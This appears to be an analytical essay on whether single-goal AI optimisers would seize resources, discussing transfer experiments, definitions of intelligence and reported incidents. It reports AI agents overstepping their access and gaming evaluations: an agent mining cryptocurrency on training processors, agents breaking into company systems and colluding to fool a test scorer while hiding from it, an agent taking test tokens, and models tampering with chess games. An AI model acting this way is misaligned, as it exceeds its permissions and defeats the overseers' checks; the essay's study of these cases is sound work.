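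Even with varied text, learning a rarely useful skill does little to reduce the network's average loss. Suppose one word in 10,000 comes from a chess record, and these words are about as hard to predict as any others. Predicting all of them perfectly would reduce the average loss by only 0.01%. A network may still learn chess, especially if it is large, but it can usually reduce its loss much more by learning something else first.

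One objection is that the network got its breadth from text written by people pursuing thousands of objectives, not from pursuing one objective itself. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to avoid this dependence on human text. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account, describes the company's method as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. A system with broad abilities trained this way would support *Reward Is Enough* much more strongly than language models do. Silver and Sutton's proposals for agents that learn from experience have also become more specific about feedback. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists measurable signals such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results.

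### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Researchers can test transfer on a smaller scale by taking a language model that already has broad ability, training it further on one subject, and testing it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that, in most of them, the gains did not carry over to other domains.

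They then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using only mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates worked solutions, here from the larger Qwen3-32B. These were their scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
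|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, while fine-tuning lowered several. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average proportional gain on other tests by the average proportional gain in mathematics. They report 79.6% for reinforcement learning on the four other reasoning tests, which cover science, programming, planning and medicine.

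Nearly all of this comes from the planning test. Without it, the remaining scores give about 15%. The original model scored so low on planning that it may often have failed to answer in the required form, and fine-tuning raised that score even more than reinforcement learning did. But the gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are substantial for a model that practised only mathematics.

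Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations before and after training. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after this type of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the models' use of logical words such as "But" and "So". This suggests reinforcement learning left most of the models' existing knowledge intact and changed how they reasoned with it.

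Other studies find modest transfer. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more balanced mix of skills than fine-tuning did, but produced limited absolute gains outside mathematics. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two small Qwen models kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and coding after similar training.

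### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

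They explain this with a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes some strategies more likely, including on problems from other subjects. In the limiting case, the model drops every strategy that training doesn't favour but keeps its original preferences among the rest. Its chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is then

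(original probability of the favoured strategies that work) / (original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose that, on a task outside mathematics, a model uses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B works. If training on mathematics eliminates A, the model's use of B rises to 75%. If it eliminates C instead, the use of B rises only to 33%, and if it eliminates B, the model always fails. Training on mathematics can therefore help or harm another skill even if the model learns no new strategy.

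Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after the mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This isn't strong evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

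*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives another reason to think that this training draws largely on abilities a model already has. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a separate model scoring the answers, improved a model's mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Conversation seems unlikely to teach that much mathematics to a model that didn't already know it.

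The damage from fine-tuning may depend on whose answers the model imitates. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's solutions made Gemma worse at every kind of task outside mathematics but made the smaller Qwen model better at some. *ROSS* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on selected parts of its own earlier answers. Training on mathematics this way improved every measured score in code and instruction following. Training on code lowered the model's score on one mathematics contest by 1.77 points and raised its scores on the other two by 1.61 and 2.70.

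### Can games teach broader skills?

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, tested transfer from games, which is closer to the case of the chess program. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, with each screen drawn as a grid of text symbols. They used the same training method on 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems, then gave all the resulting models 3,100 problems from a collection called Reasoning Gym:

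| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games gave the largest improvement, but only 1.19 percentage points more than training on mathematics (95% interval 0.38 to 2.02). Reasoning Gym itself includes games, which may have helped. The results were inconclusive on harder mathematics contests and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Of these tests, SWE-bench is the closest to the skills a program would need to take over computers, so the results are only weak evidence that playing games would teach those skills.

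The model also had 100 different games to learn from. Variety also helped in *Play to Generalize* (2025), where a seven-billion-parameter model that could read images learned simple arcade games such as Snake. It improved on unseen Atari games and on mathematics questions with pictures. Training on two games together worked better than training on either alone.

A model trained to win one game may learn only tricks that work in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that a reward for the final result can't distinguish these tricks from reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. It therefore adds a reward for abstract reasoning and another for reasoning that develops during play. Both rewards improved transfer to other tasks, but they also make the training objective less narrow.

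### When a narrow goal leads to broad competence

A single objective can produce broad ability only if the learner meets problems from many domains and its actions or predictions affect its score in each. The problems must require different abilities, with no easy shortcut that earns the same reward. Partial success must earn some reward often enough for the learner to build on it. To handle tasks it has never practised, the learner must also be able to apply what it learns in one domain to another.

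AlphaZero fails the first condition, and more training on chess wouldn't change that. A chess program that learned in a world with networks, money and people might meet the condition, but it would still need to discover early versions of useful skills before rewards could reinforce them. It might instead learn to beat its usual opponents by memorising their weaknesses, and never have a reason to learn about processors.

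Unlike a chess engine, a language model trained to win at chess has already learned about computers and people from predicting text. Chess training could narrow its goal without removing this knowledge, although the fine-tuning experiments show that further training can damage existing abilities. Developers are therefore much more likely to produce a broadly capable chess optimiser by giving a general model a chess objective than by training a chess engine until it becomes general.

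## Which AI systems have taken computing resources they were not given?

Developers now routinely give narrow tasks to general models, and a few of these models have taken resources that nobody had given them. Those few all had much wider abilities than a chess engine, and none gained lasting control of what it took. The table lists three such incidents and two cases in which Minsky's argument might lead one to expect a model with a hard problem to look for computers.

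| System | Objective | Range of abilities | What it took | Did taking it serve the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, a coding agent | Passing tests on software and other tasks | Wide | Processors meant for its training | Not in any known way |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | A good score on a security test | Wide, with great skill at hacking | Access to systems and data | Yes, if it helped them fool the scorer |
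| OpenAI agent, October 2026 | Finishing a coding task | Probably wide | Test currency | Apparently |
| Language models playing chess, 2025 | Beating a chess engine | Wide | No computers; some tampered with the game | Yes, when it worked |
| Claude, 2026 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Wide | Nothing that anyone has reported | Does not arise |

### Mining cryptocurrency for no known purpose

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME on more than a million records of agents at work (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Let It Flow*). During training, ROME used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital money by doing calculations). *Let It Flow* reports that ROME did this without being prompted to and that no task required it.

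This is the only one of the three incidents in which a model clearly diverted computing power. It only superficially resembles what Omohundro predicted, because ROME used computing power to get money, whereas Minsky's machine acquires other things to get computers. The money could have helped ROME pass its tests only if ROME had spent it on something useful, and the developers report no such purchase. They do report that the mining took capacity away from training.

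Wang and colleagues call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. "Side effect" fits the evidence better than "instrumental", which implies that the mining was a means to some end, and they don't identify one. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many actions, and ROME had learned from about a million software repositories and from records of people typing commands. It may have started mining because it had learned how to, much as Layzell's circuits picked up radio signals because they were able to. That is a guess, but it needs fewer assumptions than a hidden plan to make money.

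The evidence that ROME did this comes from its developers, who first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. They then compared the times of the security alerts with their training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The alerts recurred over several runs, in no clear pattern. The paper doesn't give the number of processors involved, the amount of money mined, or the share of episodes affected. Neither the team nor Alibaba responded immediately when the news site Axios asked about the incident for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

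ROME had a wider range of skills and actions than a narrow optimiser. Its training included logic puzzles, simulated web shops and file systems as well as code, and its developers say it can also plan trips. Because it could run commands on a networked machine, it could start a mining program, which none of AlphaZero's outputs could do.

### Breaking in to learn about the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test entered systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, and their task was to solve problems from the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI later published an investigation, as did METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises these investigations.

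Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, though not the way the test's designers intended. The agents expected the scorer to detect this and fail them. Early press accounts had said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

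This fits the form of Omohundro's argument much better than the mining does. The agents had an assigned objective, judged that something outside the task would help them achieve it, and went to get it. But they sought information rather than computing resources. A program that can tamper with the measure of its success, like Omohundro's machine that counts its own victories, may have little use for more processors.

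The agents did gain computing power indirectly, by working on one another's problems. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. When hundreds of agents worked on one agent's problem, it received far more computing power than OpenAI had allotted to that agent. The agents redirected processors that were already running OpenAI's test, so the total computing power didn't grow.

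### Why hard tasks give a stronger reason

OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. ExploitGym's designers had speculated that a few of its problems had no solution, and the agents came to the same view.

The chess-rating example suggests that breaking the rules is more likely to be worthwhile for a mediocre program with a hopeless task than for a superb one that is already winning. Suppose a program completes its task with probability q if it stays within the rules, and with probability r if it first obtains something it was not given. If failing to obtain it leaves the program with no chance of completing the task, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of obtaining it exceeds q/r. The strongest chess program was already likely to win, so it needed near-certainty. A program that could raise its chance of solving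 a hard problem from 1% to 20% needs only a 5% chance of obtaining what it lacks. If the problem is impossible within the rules, q is zero and any chance is enough.

The messages fit this pattern. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. At least part of this may be because an agent with an easy problem solves it and stops, so the agents still running and able to write messages would mostly have been those with hard problems. We can't tell from the figure how many of them had weighed up what they stood to lose.

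Some of what the agents did is hard to explain by any calculation of this kind. One investigator reported that agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own attempts, so that the group could learn something, and that other agents pressed them to do it. Some worked on improving the group's methods when this didn't particularly help with their own task. An agent that cared only about its own score would have read the messages and let others take the risks.

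The agents may have been pursuing a broader objective than the one OpenAI had assigned, such as getting ExploitGym solved by anybody. They may also have been imitating how people behave in a team. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with each other, which could have encouraged either. OpenAI has not published the prompt it used, so we can't use the instructions to decide between these explanations.

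METR and Redwood had better evidence about motives than outsiders usually get, because they read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, as OpenAI had requested, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its actions. Still, two organisations that did not build the system have examined this incident in detail, which has not happened with ROME.

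The agents held what they had taken only briefly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. They lasted even that long more because of OpenAI's monitoring, which the company found inadequate in its report, than because of any skill at keeping control. They hid their actions mostly from the automated scorer, whereas an agent that wanted to hold computers for a year would have to hide from people too.

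### Paying for a task with somebody else's tokens

An OpenAI research agent took test tokens to cover the costs of a coding task, as Dent (2026) reported in *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum To Finish A Coding Task*. Developers use these tokens on practice copies of Ethereum, a network that charges a fee for running programs. The tokens are not supposed to have any market value.

The incident was trivial, since the agent took play money, but it may be the cleanest example of an instrumental subgoal among the three. The task required a fee, the agent lacked the tokens to pay it, and it took them from somewhere else. On Ethereum the fee pays for computation, so the tokens bought a little computing. The agent took enough to finish one job, which doesn't show a tendency to accumulate, and its objective gave it no reason to continue once the code worked.

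### A chess game with a way off the board

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, ran an experiment similar to the original puzzle. It told language models to beat Stockfish at chess and had them make their moves through a computer's command line. The models had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in about 37% of its attempts, and won that way in about 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried less often. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to tamper only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

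Stockfish was also playing to win, and it was by far the better player, but it could only move pieces. The weaker player acted outside the game because it could also run commands on the computer hosting the game. In this experiment, the ability to act outside chess did not depend on skill at chess.

The comparison is imperfect because Stockfish had neither the means to cheat nor anything to gain from it. It was already winning, so its q was close to 1, while the language models' q was close to 0. One could separate the two explanations by matching Stockfish against a stronger engine, but we already know that it would keep making legal moves and lose.

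Responsible Intelligent Systems could fairly compare these models to its chess-playing military drone, although they were commercial products connected to their task in an ordinary way, through a command line. As far as the published results show, the models also didn't try to get more computers. Changing the chess position was a much easier way to win, so Minsky's intermediate step of acquiring more computers was never their best option.

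A later study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by doing something its designers had not intended. Every model tested did so at a noticeable rate in most of the settings, Grok 4 the most and the Claude models the least. Reinforcement learning on reasoning increased the rate substantially, while letting models reason for longer had only a weak effect. Countermeasures applied during use reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

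These results support Omohundro in that training for a result does seem to make models more willing to get it by unintended means. But they also support Turner, because the differences between different companies' models suggest that this tendency depends on details of training and isn't simply a consequence of having an objective and enough intelligence to see the shortcut.

### The Riemann hypothesis without a takeover

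The Riemann hypothesis has now been proved without the takeover of Earth's resources in Minsky's thought experiment. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

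The system worked with a person, Alpöge, who is an Anthropic employee. Binder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Alpöge used internal Claude models. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to a promising analogy and that Claude then far outpaced him. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate for whole numbers a device from an older proof of a related result. The timeline in Alpöge's statement runs from 6 October to 16 November.

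Nobody has reported that Claude used computing resources it was not given, but nobody has published the figures that would settle the question. In Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blogger complains that Alpöge glossed over how much computing Claude used. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions for a smaller mathematical project and guessed that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation as that project. The guess is based mainly on the size of the result, about 17 million lines of code, and the speed of the work.

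If the guess is roughly right, the project used a great deal of hardware, and people supplied it. Alpöge's employer owns or rents enormous numbers of processors and wanted the problem solved. A program with that kind of supply has much less to gain by stealing hardware than one whose owners give it little. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what Claude would have done if Anthropic had refused to supply the hardware.

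An earlier attempt is slightly more informative because it failed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a member of staff had told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the share of the relevant zeros of Riemann's function proven to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Minsky's machine would have responded to failure by getting more computers. According to Anthropic, which is again reporting on its own model, Claude instead produced a useful result on a neighbouring problem, as one would hope a good mathematician would.

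The proof is better evidence of how hard the theorem was than of how a single-minded program would behave. The story needs a theorem hard enough to make a planet's worth of computers worth having, and this one turned out to need far fewer. But such a program would act on its estimate of the difficulty, and estimates were badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, and that a Claude model asked about a 40-day window put the chance at 0.05%. Suppose a program had believed it had that chance of finding a proof, and that seizing more computers would raise it to 5%. By the formula above, it would have had reason to try if the seizure had more than a 1% chance of succeeding. Its reasoning would have been sound, even though it was wrong about needing the computers.

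Yudkowsky complained that the machine in the story has a proof as its only goal, which leaves out why people wanted one. The real case partly shares this problem, because a checker that accepts any valid proof doesn't reward short or enlightening ones. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from end to end, and a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Because the search for the proof didn't kill the mathematicians, they can still work on it, and Alpöge expects to simplify it.

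### Do real models have a single goal?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2026 essay that predictions of inevitable power-seeking rest on a hidden assumption that a model must be "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal and pursue it by cleanly calculating consequences. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex than that. He did not rule out power-seeking, and thought there was a more moderate version of the worry that didn't depend on this assumption.

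One reader defended him by distinguishing two kinds of programming agent. The first searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The second has learned to do the things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for world conquest perfectly well and still not act on it, like most people. This is close to Turner's point that a trained system need not have reward as its goal.

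A critic answered that this describes particular AI systems and does not refute the general argument. If taking resources helps to achieve difficult goals, a system that never takes them will be less capable than one that does, and somebody can build the more capable one. This reply is strong where systems compete without restraint, but much weaker where taking resources gets a system shut down. A coding agent that steals tokens is a worse product than one that asks for them, so developers have a commercial reason to train agents not to steal them.

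The incidents support Amodei's factual claims about present models. ROME's mining advanced no objective that anyone can identify, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack put the group ahead of their own scores. A system fixed on a single goal would not behave in either way. But the Hugging Face agents still broke into another company's systems, and their willingness to help each other made the attack larger than a collection of selfish agents could easily have managed. A model with many motives may lack the chess robot's reason for taking resources but still take them for another reason, or for none.

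There are too few cases to say how common this is. Companies run enormous numbers of agents, mostly out of public view, and outsiders hear only about runs that set off an alarm and that someone chose to disclose, so the count misses both unreported thefts and uneventful runs. The cases do show that a system can have the means to take computing resources without being an optimiser of the kind Omohundro described. Chess engines have taken no computing resources, though they are still the systems closest to his description, with one fixed objective and a relentless search for the best way to achieve it.

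## How do definitions of intelligence score a single-minded optimiser?

The paperclip maximiser is a machine with great abilities and one simple goal. Its score ranges from close to zero to the top of the scale across the main definitions of intelligence. Existing systems don't settle whether such a machine would count as intelligent, because a chess engine is narrow on almost any definition, and the models that have taken resources so far had wide abilities and no single goal.

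To compare the definitions, we can apply each of them to three simplified agents:

- A *chess engine* plays superbly and can do nothing else.
- A *modest generalist* does half as well as possible at everything.
- A *paperclip maximiser* could do almost anything, but only does what leads to more paperclips.

### Average reward over all environments

The best-known formal definition is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which summarises about 70 earlier definitions.

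In their framework, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. Always guessing one head is the best strategy with fair coins, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

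The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
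- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward this preference. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

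Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The third is chess when we test the engine and a paperclip factory when we test the maximiser.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess engine's reward | Paperclip maximiser's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing whichever button is lit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
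| A small maze | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess or a paperclip factory | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Υ** | | **0.4375** | **0.125** | **0.125** |

The generalist scores much higher than the chess engine, although it is mediocre at everything. Its lead would be far greater with realistic weights, because the rules of chess take many more than three bits to describe. If the shortest description took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add 2^(−1000) to the engine's score, a number with about 300 zeros between the decimal point and the first non-zero digit.

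Legg and Hutter judged Deep Blue the same way, ranking it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats whatever has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. They also remarked that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

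The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Υ can't be calculated exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment, so rankings like the one for Deep Blue are based on argument rather than measurement. Legg and Hutter were not sure that a human would score highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from our own senses.

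### An agent that ignores the reward

We can infer little about what the paperclip maximiser can do from its score of 0.125. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but decided against it because that would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but that would require the agent to understand too much language, and it doesn't work well even with dogs and cats. A reward signal avoids both problems, but using one assumes that an agent will pursue whatever the environment rewards, which a paperclip maximiser by definition won't do.

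The optimiser might still collect the rewards if doing so served its own goal. If it predicted that a good test result would persuade people to put it in charge of a factory, it could earn full marks in all three environments and score 0.875, the maximum. The only difference from when it scored 0.125 would be that it now expected a high score to serve its goal. Its abilities would be the same.

Bennett (2025) notes in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that the definition treats intelligence as separable from goals and so endorses the orthogonality thesis. The low score is therefore rather odd, since the formula doesn't distinguish the paperclip maximiser, the thesis's best-known example, from a specialist unless the maximiser cooperates with the test.

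Bennett mainly objects that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software. He writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Changing the hardware can change the result while the software stays the same, and a chess program that seized more computers would be changing its hardware in this way. The formula for Υ treats AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move and AlphaZero with 800 billion as two different agents. It can score the program before and after it takes over computers, but the agent π has no hardware to gain or lose.

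### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it's written in. Legg and Hutter knew this and relied on a theorem that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. Ten bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but they can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

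Suppose the reference machine in the toy case has a built-in command for chess, which gives chess a weight of 0.5, the buttons 0.25 and the maze 0.125. The generalist still scores 0.4375, because it earns half the reward on each task. The chess engine scores 0.5, so it now counts as more intelligent than the generalist.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem has no limit. For any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof uses an environment that gives ordinary rewards as long as the agent does exactly what the favoured behaviour prescribes. After the first departure, it never gives a reward again, a condition they call hell. If the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, the best policy is to follow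 the prescribed behaviour. Even AIXI can score close to the minimum if it reasons with one reference machine and is scored with another. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural and would like a principle that excludes them. One proposal is to allow only machines that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short program. This would probably help against a machine rigged to favour AlphaZero, because their construction writes the favoured behaviour into the machine, and AlphaZero's network takes a lot of code to describe. It would help much less against a machine rigged to favour doing nothing, which takes hardly any code to describe. Leike and Hutter also point out that somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine.

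Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That is plausible here, because a generalist will outscore a chess engine on any machine not designed around chess. However, the 2015 result rules out treating Υ as a neutral measure independent of human judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects any use of Occam's razor to set the weights, though it welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

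### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's measure suits the paperclip maximiser better, because it begins with the agent's own ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that the agent would consider at least as good as the one it achieved, and asks how small a share of all possible outcomes they are:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

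In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation. Hitting a target that makes up one outcome in a million takes about 20 bits, and one in a trillion takes about 40.

To apply this, we need to know the agent's goal. Yudkowsky would infer it from behaviour, and only where a goal predicts more than a mechanical description does. We can predict a coin that always lands heads without supposing that it is trying to. Ascribing the goal of winning to a strong chess engine is useful, because it lets us predict that the engine will beat us even though we can't predict its next move. A paperclip maximiser's goal would be just as easy to infer once it had turned enough of its surroundings into paperclips.

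The score also depends on which outcomes one counts. If a game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, all equally likely by default, a win scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the default is instead a player who moves at random and would beat this opponent once in a billion games, the same win scores about 30 bits. The generalist's score would depend on its goals, but the paperclip maximiser's would be enormous under nearly any way of counting outcomes, because almost no random arrangement of the Earth's matter contains as many paperclips as it would make.

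Raw bits of optimisation power are a poor guide to intelligence, as Yudkowsky himself said. In a discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky's follow-up to the proposal, a commenter called Toby compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical bits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs succeed, so a few lines of code can exert 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. The second is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Far more outputs succeed, so the composer gets a lower score for much harder work. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. For someone trying outputs at random, it would be harder than the song. He thought a notion of impressiveness should be built on top of optimisation power, by asking how hard it is to find a program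 that does the job.

Measuring intelligence by outcomes can also reward luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the money at each yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, and the man shoots them. A dim player who had failed to notice the pattern might say no, survive and so score higher. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers scoring actions by the bits they can be expected to achieve, which fixes this problem but still ignores effort. In the discussion of that post, a commenter imagined two buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation.

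Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two conditions to optimisation power. The cross-domain condition disqualifies the chess engine, which has many bits of optimisation power on a board and none anywhere else. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives a related test, under which nothing deserves a very high score if it couldn't make a simple wooden wagon even when given hands and a reason to try. Yudkowsky also wanted the definition to give credit for creative shortcuts, such as lifting the opponent's queen off the board, which nothing forbids in real life. The paperclip maximiser passes easily because pursuing its one goal would require it to optimise in mining, metallurgy and politics.

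### Does seizing computers lower the score?

The efficiency condition is harder to apply to a takeover. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. If two agents achieve equally good results, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be optimising more intelligently.

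Suppose a program starts with ten computers and exerts 40 bits of optimisation power. Each time it seizes more computers, it can reach outcomes a million times rarer, which adds 20 bits.

| Computers in use | Bits | Bits per computer in use | Bits per starting computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.008 | 8 |

If we define intelligence as what the program achieves divided by all the resources it uses, its score falls by a factor of 500 as it becomes more successful. If we divide by only the computers it started with, its score doubles, because the seized machines now count as part of the achievement.

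The ratio of bits to hardware doesn't have to fall, because bits add up over independent problems. A program that used twice the hardware to win twice as many separate games would double its bits and keep the same ratio. Omohundro's robot, which counts total wins, would use its computers this way. A program looking for perfect play in a single game would get diminishing returns, so it would score as less and less intelligent as it added hardware.

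Counting only starting resources has its own drawbacks. Even the Morris worm would score well, so the condition on domains would have to exclude it. Also, if two programs each had 10,000 computers and produced identical results, but one had seized its machines and the other had received them from its owner, they would get very different scores, though someone watching them work might see no difference.

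Legg and Hutter would avoid the problem by leaving resources out of the definition, because they considered a resource limit either superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This fits ordinary usage better than dividing by resources does, but it gives a program full credit for results that come from a larger data centre. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that because of natural selection, which designed every living thing and so looks as intelligent as any engineer if time and failed attempts are ignored. He thought engineers with 3.85 billion years and as many experiments would produce far better designs.

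### Hanson's objection

In response to Yudkowsky's proposal, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. He also thought that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". Economists describe a factory by a *production function*, which gives its output for every combination of inputs, such as labour and machinery. One could describe a mind the same way and then ask how much its output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed.

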